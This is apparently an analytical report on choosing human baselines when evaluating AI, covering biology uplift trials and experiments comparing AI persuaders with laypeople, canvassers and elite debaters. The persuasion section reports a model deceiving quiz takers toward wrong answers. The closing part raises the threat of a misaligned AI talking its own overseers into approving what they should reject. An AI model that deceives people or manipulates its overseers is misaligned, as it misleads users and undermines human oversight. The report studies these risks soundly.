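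The two studies also show how hard it is to choose a task of the right difficulty. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend one that almost nobody in the control group can complete, because otherwise AI has little room to improve the result. Their own task was too easy by this standard. But in the larger trial, the full set of core tasks was so hard that almost nobody finished with AI either. As one remedy, Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest splitting the work into segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, so that everyone contributes data on every stage. The larger trial did this only in part, since people had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce a virus.

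### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

If novices failed because they lacked practical skill, better models might not help them much. If they failed because the models gave bad advice, newer models could change the result. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, reports a November 2026 analysis in which researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, examined the trial's chat records and laboratory notebooks.

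In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a way to join them before starting the practical work. According to the original data, 56 people in the AI group requested the right pieces, but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most had failed at the laboratory bench. However, many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces and then used those. According to the notebooks, only 29 people used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. The success rate at the bench could therefore have been as high as 12 out of 29, or 41%, rather than 21%.

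Choosing the pieces was a purely computational problem, and the models often got it wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The researchers expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

If a newer model had guided all 60 people who requested materials to the right choices, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task. That is 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet-only group. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly despite bad advice may also have been the more careful workers. Even so, the trial's result for this task is a poor guide to what current models can do.

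No public trial seems to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models, though Active Site says it is committed to doing so. After seeing the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters predicted that 7% of an AI group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. They predicted this before the analysis of the chat records came out and may have relied too heavily on a figure based on four people.

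### Did the novices use AI badly?

Another objection is that the participants didn't get the most out of the models. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image. A photograph could have helped a model spot a problem. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

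Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. This is weak evidence against the idea that more use would have changed the result, because the study did not randomly assign how much people used the models, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions.

Real novices may use AI badly too, so a trial that gave everyone expert coaching would not represent them. But a determined attacker could spend months learning to use a model well, or use software that someone else had built around it. A third group, trained intensively to use AI for laboratory work, would show how much skill with AI matters.

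Other features of the trial could make AI look more dangerous than it is. Participants had a working laboratory and all the materials they needed, and they did each task separately. A real attacker would have to obtain the materials, set up a laboratory and make all the stages work together, so a good result in the trial would not have shown that a novice could carry out a whole project.

### Would experts be more relevant?

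People who already have some training may benefit from AI sooner than novices because they know what to ask, notice wrong answers and can carry out good advice. If so, a company that waits for a novice trial to show uplift will learn of the danger late. Not all past attackers were novices. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate training in science.

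The main reason to study novices is that there are far more of them than experts, so even a small rise in their success rate could add many potential attackers. Novices are also easier to compare with one another because they all start with roughly the same lack of experience, whereas trained people range from recent graduates to professors with twenty years in the laboratory.

One solution is for each expert to do two similar tasks, one with AI and one with only the internet, with half the experts using AI first. Each expert then serves as their own control, which removes much of the variation between people from the comparison. The tasks would have to be equally difficult, and different enough that the first didn't teach the experts how to do the second.

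Luca Righetti, the METR researcher who worked on the 2025 trial, gives other reasons why trials of experts are harder to run. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, success is difficult to define when the research is new, and work closer to real weapons needs stricter oversight. He recommends starting pilot studies now.

### Fitting trials around model releases

The trial needed long preparation and then ran for eight weeks, during which four new frontier models came out. AI companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Righetti therefore suggests testing every new model on written benchmarks and running large laboratory trials about twice a year to check whether the benchmarks are still a good guide.

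This works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after a trial shows that the model is more dangerous than expected. The company can do that with a model running on its own servers, but not with an open model that people have already downloaded, so the trial of an open model would have to come before release.

The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million that METR gives for LAB-Bench, a set of written biology questions. Finding people who can run such a trial is harder than paying for it, since this one needed a team of four for more than a year. Safeguards take months to build and test, so Righetti advises companies to have them ready before a trial shows that they are needed.

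## Why do written biology tasks show larger gains than laboratory work?

Written tasks show larger gains mainly because a model can write much of the answer itself, whereas in a laboratory a person has to carry out its advice by hand. Scoring also exaggerates the difference. On many written tests, people without AI score very low, so even a small improvement looks large as a ratio. Other tests award marks for plans that would fail in practice.

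### Novices on eight sets of written tasks

The 4.16-fold gain that Zhang and colleagues reported comes from 57 novices and eight sets of tasks, which ranged from multiple-choice questions to a virus-design exercise lasting up to 13 hours. Ten of the novices, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, psychology and film, answered six sets of questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical training and could program. They usually did one coding or design task each, either with or without AI. People with AI could use several 2025 models at once, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

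The figure of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63–6.87) is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so they grow faster than accuracy. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4.

The gain varied greatly between tasks. The first two rows below are sets of questions about practical problems in working with viruses and other organisms that infect people.

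| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | 22.6 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | 30.9 |
| Coding task on DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | 61.1 |
| Virus-design exercise | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 | −4.8 |

The virology questions have the highest ratio, but the other two tasks on which AI helped show larger gains in percentage points.

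In the virus-design exercise, AI made no significant difference. Everyone had received the published paper that describes the main method, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage. If they are right, much of AI's benefit on other tasks came from finding the relevant knowledge, and AI helps less when people already have the key document.

On several tests, models scored higher alone than novices did with AI. The best model alone scored 49.2% on a set of molecular biology questions, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. Novices with AI beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, by 27.8% to 21.1%. But some of those questions were online in full and a few participants found them, so this is weak evidence that people and models work well together.

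About 80% of the people with AI asked a model for direct answers to key questions. Their scores therefore partly measure the model's own knowledge, minus the points they lost by asking badly or distrusting correct answers. A novice who copied the best model's answers would have shown more uplift on most of these tests.

### How all-or-nothing marking stretches a ratio

Each question in the virology set and several other sets lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if the person selects every correct one. This keeps scores low, which makes the ratios between them high.

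Suppose every question had five statements and people judged each one independently. A score of 5.1% would mean judging 55% of the statements correctly, little better than chance, and a score of 27.7% would mean judging 77% correctly. The score would have increased by a factor of 5.4, while accuracy on each statement increased by a factor of only 1.4. Real questions vary in length and their statements are related, so these numbers are rough.

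One reason to mark strictly is that a single false belief can ruin an experiment. Zhang and colleagues also used a measure that gives credit for nearly correct answers, and the people with AI did better on that too. The AI did help them, but a score five times as high doesn't mean they knew five times as much.

### Three baselines that can disagree

Biology evaluations commonly use two other baselines besides novices with only the internet. Both compare the model with people who already have the skills.

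Experts scored about 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test. They could use any resource except AI models and colleagues, and had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The novices with AI who beat them in Zhang and colleagues' study had up to 90 minutes, at least three times as long. The scores of novices with only the internet hardly changed as they worked, but experts might have made better use of the extra time.

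Leading models passed the expert score long ago. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) reports that the language model Beam scored 52% on the text-only questions, against 21.1% for experts. Beam tied for third place among 13 models, so at least four models scored more than double the expert score. The expert score therefore no longer helps to tell these models apart.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes the other skilled baseline, which comes from a test by Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to engineer gene therapies. Participants had to use a small set of measurements to predict how well other RNA sequences would work and then design better ones. Since 2018, Dyno had given the test to 57 people from the top of the American job market for biologists who use machine learning.

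On average over eight attempts, Mythos Preview did better than 75% of the specialists on both parts of the task, and better than 90% on prediction. It did not beat the best person on either part. Anthropic does not say whether recent participants could use AI, so the baseline may not be purely non-AI. The specialists had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, which probably cost far less than the specialists' time. A larger budget might have raised the model's score.

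### Anthropic's trials and their control groups

The first trials of this kind found little benefit from language models. In a 2024 RAND study, Mouton, Lucas and Guest found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with a model and those written with only the internet. Refusals hindered some of the teams that had a model. In the same year, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students. The model raised the accuracy of their answers on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points among experts and 0.25 among students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both trials used models far weaker than today's.

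The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had 8 to 10 contractors. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of points that a good plan should cover. Zhang and colleagues note that the uplift in such trials contributed to the stricter safety designation of Claude Opus 4. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, listed no human uplift trial for six other AI companies, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

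Anthropic later recruited biologists with PhD-level training but no experience with biological weapons or defence against them. They had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a hard-to-make virus that scientists had already made and described. Graders scored the protocols on a 96-point rubric and counted critical errors, which were any of 18 kinds of mistake that would each make the whole procedure fail.

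| Who wrote the protocol | Size of group | Internet-only control | Average critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 | 10 | 11 people | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6 people | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | the same 6 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | the same 6 | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the internet-only group, according to Anthropic. The text gives no error count for the internet-only group, though, so readers can't compare that group's errors with the 4.3. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one had two critical errors.

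Small differences between the rows probably mean little. The biologists with Opus 4.5 made fewer errors than those with the newer Opus 4.6, perhaps by chance or because they could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. More importantly, the last two rows show that adding a trained biologist to Mythos Preview did not reduce the number of errors. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that people working with a model often do no better than the model alone.

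In another trial, ten PhD-level biologists used Mythos Preview to write detailed plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Anthropic did not report an internet-only comparison group. The graders had to estimate from each finished plan how much the model had helped its author, which is difficult without seeing what similar people write on the same task when they don't use the model. They judged that no plan was both helped greatly by the model and likely to succeed.

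### Do novices or experts gain more?

In OpenAI's trial, experts gained more than students, though chance could explain the difference. Several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic independently concluded the opposite, that the model helps most where the user knows least. One warned that this might be an illusion, because people find it hard to recognise errors outside their own field.

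In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices were wrong more often than right even when they felt certain. Those who said they were 100% confident were right about 45% of the time with AI and about 35% without it, so AI made their confidence somewhat more reliable.

No trial described here gave novices and experts the same written task, each group with and without a current model. Such a trial would show which group gains more.

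### Why the gain shrinks in the laboratory

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap between written and laboratory results, because the intervals around the two estimates barely overlap. Hong and colleagues' combined estimate of how much AI raises success on a typical laboratory task has an interval with an upper limit of 2.62, expressed as a ratio. The interval for the written tasks, converted from odds to accuracy, starts at about 2.4.

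Part of the gap comes from expressing gains as ratios. In the laboratory, 55.3% of the internet-only group succeeded at growing cells, so the ratio for that task could not have exceeded 1.8. It was 1.25, compared with 5.4 on the virology questions. The gains were much closer in percentage points, at 13.5 and 22.6. But the ratios were still only 0.85 to 1.58 on laboratory tasks where 7% to 18% of the internet-only group succeeded, so low scores in that group can't explain the whole gap.

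The participants also had different backgrounds. About half the novices in the laboratory trial came from biological fields, while the people who answered most of Zhang and colleagues' questions had little scientific background. People who start out knowing less have more to gain from a model that can give the answers.

Hands-on skill probably accounts for much of the rest. A novice can copy a correct answer without understanding it, but laboratory work needs practised movements and judgement that can't be copied. Even among the laboratory participants with AI who used the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method, more than half failed. Confident mistakes also do more harm in a laboratory, where a wrong instruction can waste days, than on a test, where a wrong answer loses one mark.

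Marking by rubric further widens the gap between written and laboratory gains, because a plan can earn many points and still be useless. Biologists with Mythos Preview earned better marks than the control group, but their protocols contained an average of four errors that would each have ruined the procedure. A laboratory trial measures whether the procedure works, and by that standard every group would have scored zero. That standard may be too harsh, since a skilled team could notice and correct errors. But Anthropic says that even a perfect protocol would leave a significant gap between having a plan and carrying it out, because the work is difficult for experts too.

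### One model, several verdicts

These trials and tests make Mythos Preview look very different depending on the comparison.

| Compared with | Result for Mythos Preview | Impression |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with the internet, Virology Capabilities Test | 57.4% against 22.1% | Alarming |
| Biologists with only the internet, protocol trial | Significantly better protocols | Alarming |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6, protocol trial | 4.3 critical errors against 6.6 | A moderate step |
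| 57 specialists, sequence design | Top quarter, but below the best | Mixed |
| Anthropic's target, protocol trial | 4.3 critical errors; the target was below 1.8 | Reassuring |
| A world-leading expert, as judged by testers | Typical rating 2 out of 4 | Reassuring |

The last row comes from more than a dozen specialists who tried to plan an attack with the model's help and then rated the model. On their scale, 0 meant nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search, and 4 meant insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Two biologists gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4.

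Anthropic has two thresholds for biological weapons that call for different baselines. The lower one covers helping people with basic technical training produce known weapons. Anthropic found it hard to tell whether Mythos Preview had crossed this threshold, but applied strong protections anyway. The higher one covers helping expert-backed teams create new weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. Anthropic interprets this as help equivalent to constant access to a world-leading expert, and concluded that the model fell short.

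A demanding baseline is reasonable for the higher threshold, because a model that beats a search engine may still be of little use to a team of specialists. But the protocol trial, which concerns known viruses, set a target that did not take the control group's results into account. A model could multiply the number of nearly complete protocols and still miss the target of fewer than 1.8 critical errors. Reporting the number of errors with and without the model would show both how much it helps and how far the protocols are from working.

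### From test results to decisions

As models improve, these decisions depend more on judgement. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5, a later model, did not cross the higher threshold either, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought the model could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers without safeguards. In the earlier system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic had conceded that on a very literal reading of the threshold, many models already gave such teams "significant help" simply by making them more productive. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a change to this threshold.

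The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results for the newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. In a task on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and 14 of 16 said the same of a second task, on rare earths. But no report has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

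These figures rely on people's guesses about the baseline instead of a measurement. Such guesses can be badly wrong, as the virologists' forecasts for the laboratory trial were. The participants who used Mythos 5.2 were also judging work they had not tried to do without it. The rise from 8.4 to 15 days may still be informative if the graders made similar errors both times.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not cross the higher threshold, but he objects to how Anthropic decides. He calls its judgements about small improvements "a function of vibes", because the company collects a lot of data without making clear what result would have changed its conclusion. He also doubts that the method would reveal a sudden jump in danger before it happened.

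The criticism that the thresholds are unclear is fair for the higher one, but less so for individual tests such as the protocol trial, for which Anthropic stated a target. Setting a target for the overall decision is harder, because that decision has to combine the opinions of a few experts with test scores that measure different things. Anthropic could more easily replace the graders' estimate by giving some specialists the same task and 16 hours with only the internet, and giving a few of them the full 15 days.

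## Which human persuaders should AI be compared with?

In one large study of text conversations, leading AI models changed people's political opinions more than any group of humans tested, including world debating champions. The AI's lead over ordinary people recruited online was twice as large as its lead over top debaters who had trained with the AI. The lead disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person.

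A fuzzer is the same program for everyone who downloads it, but a human persuader may be someone earning £12 an hour on a survey website or a professional who has had 10,000 conversations. Evaluators therefore have to decide whom to recruit, how to pay them and how much help to give them.

### From online workers to world champions

In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age, from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. Software randomly assigned each participant to a human or an AI model without telling them which. An active control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political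 subject.

The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the table, opinion change is how many points a group moved people relative to the neutral chat.

| Human persuaders | Basic hourly pay | Preparation | Opinion change | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
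| 87 laypeople selected by tournament | £24 | About 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | £30 | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI moved opinions by about 13 points, roughly 2.7 times as much as the random laypeople did but only 1.3 times as much as the coached debaters. Even an accurate comparison with random laypeople alone would have given an evaluator a poor idea of how AI compares with skilled persuaders.

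The laypeople came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. To find the selected group, Hackenburg and colleagues held a four-round tournament in which 1,154 Prolific workers tried to persuade other people, and invited roughly the top tenth. The selected group was 2.5 points more persuasive than the random group. It also had more practice, better pay and a chance at prizes of up to £1,000, so talent may explain only part of the difference.

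The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted for the policies on which they expected to be most persuasive, and every other group then used the same ones. For each conversation, the debaters earned a bonus that depended on how well they did relative to the AI.

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved someone's opinion, and check what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could be chance (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5).

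The table may understate how much coaching helped, because the 4.6 and the 4.1 come from different calculations. The 4.6 uses AI's average result across three experiments. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared the debaters only with the AI in the same experiment, AI's lead fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after it. This drop is larger than the debaters' own improvement, so part of it is probably because the AI scored slightly lower in the second experiment.

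Each lead in the table has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The gap between random laypeople and coached debaters is too large to dismiss as noise, but the order of the groups in between is uncertain. Canvassers paid £140 an hour did no better than tournament winners paid £24 an hour. A tournament may be a reasonable way for an evaluator who can't recruit world champions to find strong persuaders, though this one took 9,475 conversations.

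### Could one brilliant person still beat the AI?

Because a group average could hide an exceptional individual, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for every human persuader in the first two experiments. The best, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points, below AI's average of 13.9.

The study's method pulls each person's score towards the group average, because a few lucky conversations can inflate anyone's score. This is sensible, but it also makes an exceptional persuader harder to detect. The debaters had only about 18 conversations each in the first experiment, and the random laypeople had about eight. Without this adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's. If everyone had been as good as the AI, chance alone could have produced about 16. The data therefore give no sign of a person who is more persuasive than the AI, although they can't rule out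 one among people the study didn't recruit.

The audience changed AI's lead as much as the choice of human did. The lead was 8.7 points among people who were initially fairly opposed to the policy and 3.7 among those who were fairly favourable. This may be partly because people who already agree have less room to move up the scale. Across the ten policies, the lead ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points. An evaluator could therefore get a large or small lead against the same debaters by choosing different topics or participants, which is a good reason to fix both before seeing any results.

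### Slowing the AI down

In the first experiment, debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply. The AI wrote 294 words and began replying in less than a second. To find out how much these differences in speed and length mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI that waited an average of 92 seconds and aimed for an average of 51 words.

The delay was easy to set, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely. The researchers corrected for this by giving each model a new target every day:

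target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations completed. Suppose half the conversations are done and the model has averaged 61 words per message, compared with the debaters' 51. Its target for the rest is (51 − 0.5 × 61) / 0.5, or 41 words, which would bring its overall average back to 51.

With these limits, the AI lost 4.2 points of persuasive effect and tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The limits cut the checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. People also thought the AI's arguments were weaker and felt they had learned less. Their ratings of how enjoyable it was and how well it understood them fell only about half as much.

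Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that AI's advantage comes largely from delivering more information faster. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims predicted persuasive effect very well. But the experiment changed speed and length together, so it can't show which mattered more. The number of claims also doesn't explain everything. The coached debaters made only four or five checkable claims per conversation, judging by the reported increase, yet they matched an AI that made about 12. They seem to have made more persuasive claims, or to have persuaded people in ways that counting claims doesn't measure.

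### Is the limit fair?

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, a newsletter about AI research, calls the limits "artificial constraints" on the AI. The essay *Gradual disempowerment from AI in competitive debating*, by someone with about eight years of competitive debating experience, finds the evidence more mixed and argues that the verdict depends mostly on what one considers a fair comparison.

The limit is fair if the question is whether AI argues better than people per word, and by that measure the coached debaters did about as well as the AI. Without the limit, we can't tell from a result whether the model found better arguments or just typed faster.

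When an evaluation measures danger, though, speed and volume are part of the capability. Evaluators wouldn't limit a fuzzer to the number of inputs a person could type, because an attacker wouldn't. Similarly, someone who runs an openly labelled political chatbot has no reason to slow it to a human debater's pace, so the unrestricted result is the better estimate of what that person could achieve in a similar conversation.

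However, someone who runs fake accounts might choose to slow the AI down. People rated the restricted version 7.5 points more human-like than the unrestricted one, and a 300-word reply that arrives in a second obviously comes from a machine. The restricted result may therefore be more realistic for covert persuasion. Even with the restrictions, the AI matched coached elite debaters and had about twice the effect of random laypeople.

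The humans were under artificial limits too. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep out text from other AI models, and the persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. They had to write every message during the conversation, whereas in a real campaign a person could paste in paragraphs that colleagues had written and checked weeks earlier. If AI wins mainly by supplying more information, these limits may explain much of its advantage.

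A future experiment could test this without giving the human debaters any help from AI. They could write a library of facts and answers in advance, then insert passages from it through the chat software. If they persuaded people almost as well as the unrestricted AI did, ordinary preparation and a simple tool could provide much of the AI's advantage. If they didn't, the AI's skill in choosing and adapting information would look more important.

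### Professional canvassers and real donations

Debaters are trained to win arguments before judges, which isn't quite the same as changing the mind of the person they are talking to. The third experiment therefore used 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. AI beat them by 5.9 points, a larger lead than it had over the debaters. Despite years of practice with the public, the canvassers were not the strongest baseline on political questions, though the policies were probably outside their usual work and they had no paid preparation.

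The fourth experiment gave 18 canvassers from the firm AppcoUK a task from their own line of work, raising money for Save the Children. The firm's team had collected £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Participants had a bonus of £1 and could give any part of it to the charity after the conversation. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

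In the June 2026 version of the paper, people gave an average of 17.2 pence more after talking to the AI, and 6.4 pence more after talking to a canvasser, than after a neutral chat. The AI persuaded more people to donate something, and those who donated gave more.

The paper's summary describes this as nearly three times the canvassers' effect. That ratio is very uncertain, because the confidence interval for the canvassers' effect runs from zero to 12.8 pence. If their true effect were close to zero, the ratio would be very large, and if it were near the top of the interval, the AI might be well under twice as effective. The difference of 10.8 pence is more certain, with an interval from 6.4 to 15.1 pence.

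The difference is still only pennies, and Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that decisions about a fraction of a pound may tell us little about ordinary donations. The canvassing firm's record supports this objection. Its 22,583 donors gave an average of about £36.50 each, and someone deciding whether to give that much has more reason to resist a stranger's appeal. The experiment shows only that AI's advantage extends from stated opinions to behaviour that costs very little.

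Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants again in September 2026, about ten months after the first two experiments and about five months after the other two. The changes in opinion had shrunk substantially, whether a human or an AI had caused them, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations.

### A result about text, and about strangers

The paper's first version concluded that AI was a more capable "conversational persuader" than the most expert humans the researchers could recruit. The November 2026 revision limits this conclusion to text-based conversation, and its new title states the same limit. Text gives the AI an advantage it would partly lose elsewhere. On a phone call, nobody can deliver 294 words at once, so the restricted version of the AI may be a better guide to how a talking AI would compare with people.

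Human persuaders may also be more persuasive when they are heard or seen. A canvasser on a doorstep can use tone of voice, appearance and a sense of when to stop talking. There is little evidence that this advantage is large. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which political messages on video were only slightly more persuasive than text. But none of those studies compared a champion debater with a current AI model in phone calls to the same voters.

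Researchers can now run experiments with live AI calls. Dolan (2026), in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*, describes one with 4,300 American adults, in which giving the AI a male or female voice made no meaningful difference to how persuasive it was. That result compares AI voices with each other, but a comparison with human callers would show whether AI keeps its lead when everyone has to speak at a normal pace.

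All the human persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge in the revised paper that AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. A friend or a local doctor might do better than a world champion debater with the same arguments, so elite debaters are not necessarily the strongest human baseline.

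### Paid laypeople in a quiz

An earlier pair of experiments suggests that AI's lead also depends on the model and on whether what it argues is true. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) gave people a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some worked alone. Others chatted with a persuader, who argued for the correct answer on some questions and the wrong one on the rest. The human persuaders were laypeople who earned a bonus when the quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting, and the quiz takers earned money for being right.

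| Correct answers | Persuader argues for the right answer | Persuader argues for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| With a human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| With Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who worked alone got 70.2% right. Human persuaders changed that by 7.8 percentage points in either direction. Claude raised it by 12.2 points when truthful and lowered it by 15.1 when deceptive, nearly twice the drop caused by deceptive humans.

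The group that worked alone is essential to that comparison, because they chose the wrong answer almost 30% of the time without any persuasion. Liu and colleagues also report that when the persuader wanted people to choose a wrong answer, they did so 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with humans. The ratio of these figures, about 1.3, understates Claude's advantage because most of both figures is not due to the persuader.

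The second experiment replaced Claude with DeepSeek v3, and the overall lead over humans shrank to about three points, which was not statistically significant. DeepSeek was significantly better than people only at promoting wrong answers. This comparison is weaker than the first, because Liu and colleagues didn't recruit new human persuaders but reused the first experiment's human results for the question types that both experiments included.

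AI's advantage also shrank during the quiz. On the first question, Claude's success rate at persuading people was about 13 points higher than the humans', but this lead fell by roughly one point per question, which would leave about four points by the tenth. DeepSeek started about seven points ahead and had lost its lead by the end. The human persuaders' success rate stayed the same throughout. Most of the AI's decline came on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. People who had confidently rejected such an argument were less likely to follow the AI afterwards, apparently because they had learned not to trust it.

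Results from a single conversation may therefore overstate how well a deceptive AI would do against a person over a longer acquaintance. Later models might be better at keeping people's trust, so the rate of decline in this experiment may not apply to current ones.

Another weakness of the human baseline was that Liu and colleagues did not let participants search the web, unlike the biology trials, where people without AI could look things up. Many of the questions were trivia, for which a language model can draw on a large store of facts. A person with a search engine might have made a better case.

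### Debates before an audience

Experienced debaters did better against an older model. In *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took part in 100 written debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Five people rated each anonymised debate. The model won 51.2% of the time and came sixth among the 21 debaters by average score.

A 51.2% win rate is close to a tie, and the sample is too small to say much more. A hundred debates can't produce that percentage, so it is presumably based on the 500 individual ratings. The margin of error would be more than four percentage points even if those ratings were independent, and it is wider because five people judged each debate. The human debaters averaged only five debates each, so the ranking is rough.

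The model scored higher than people on clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on most measures of substance, such as evidence and originality. An evaluator who measured only style would have concluded that the model did better than people.

Llama's near-tie and the newer models' clear lead over elite debaters suggest progress, but they can't show how much, because the tasks also differed. Belluzzo and colleagues' debaters were trying to impress people who read the exchange, while those in the later study had to change the mind of the person answering them.

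A well-known 2019 contest also differed from the others because it took place aloud in front of an audience. IBM's Project Debater, a system built specifically for debating, argued for subsidising preschools against Harish Natarajan, a former European champion. According to the debater's essay, support for the AI's side fell from 79% to 62%, while support for Natarajan's rose from 13% to 30%. Natarajan won on persuasion, though he also started with far more people to win over. Yet 58% of the audience thought the AI had done more to enrich their knowledge, against 20% for Natarajan.

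*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies that found AI and humans about equally persuasive overall. Much of the variation in results depended on the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. An evaluator can't tell from such an average how a new model would compare with a particular kind of human persuader.

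### Matching the persuader to the threat

Linch proposes four levels of persuasive ability: the median person, the median professional, people at the peak of their field (such as Bill Clinton in face-to-face political conversation), and superhuman persuasion. Linch guesses that current AI is between the first two levels. This is lower than the experiments suggest, partly because Linch gives more weight to the apparent scarcity of real-world effects. It is also partly because Linch defines persuasion much more broadly, to include building relationships, attracting attention and influencing whole populations, none of which a 14-minute chat with a stranger measures.

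The ladder is useful even to someone who disagrees with that guess, because each step suits a different claim. To test whether a campaign could replace its paid staff with AI, the natural baseline is the people it would otherwise hire, with their usual scripts and training. Canvassers and tournament winners come closest to this baseline. If a company or critic claims that a model is superhuman, a comparison with random laypeople is irrelevant, and even one with elite debaters may not be enough, since debating is only one kind of persuasive skill.

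Random laypeople are still useful because they are easy to recruit in large numbers. Evaluators can include them in every study to see whether a change in AI's lead over them comes from a better model or from different topics and participants. But beating them shows only that a model is more persuasive than an ordinary person with little reason to try hard, and a safety threshold would rarely depend on that.

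Hackenburg and colleagues also mention the risk that an AI system with harmful aims could influence the people responsible for checking it. Those people would be specialists who deal with the system repeatedly and know that it is an AI. A suitable human baseline would be a knowledgeable colleague, not a canvasser or a debating champion. The colleague would have weeks rather than minutes to talk them into approving something they should reject.

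## How does AI persuasion compare with ordinary campaigns and scams?

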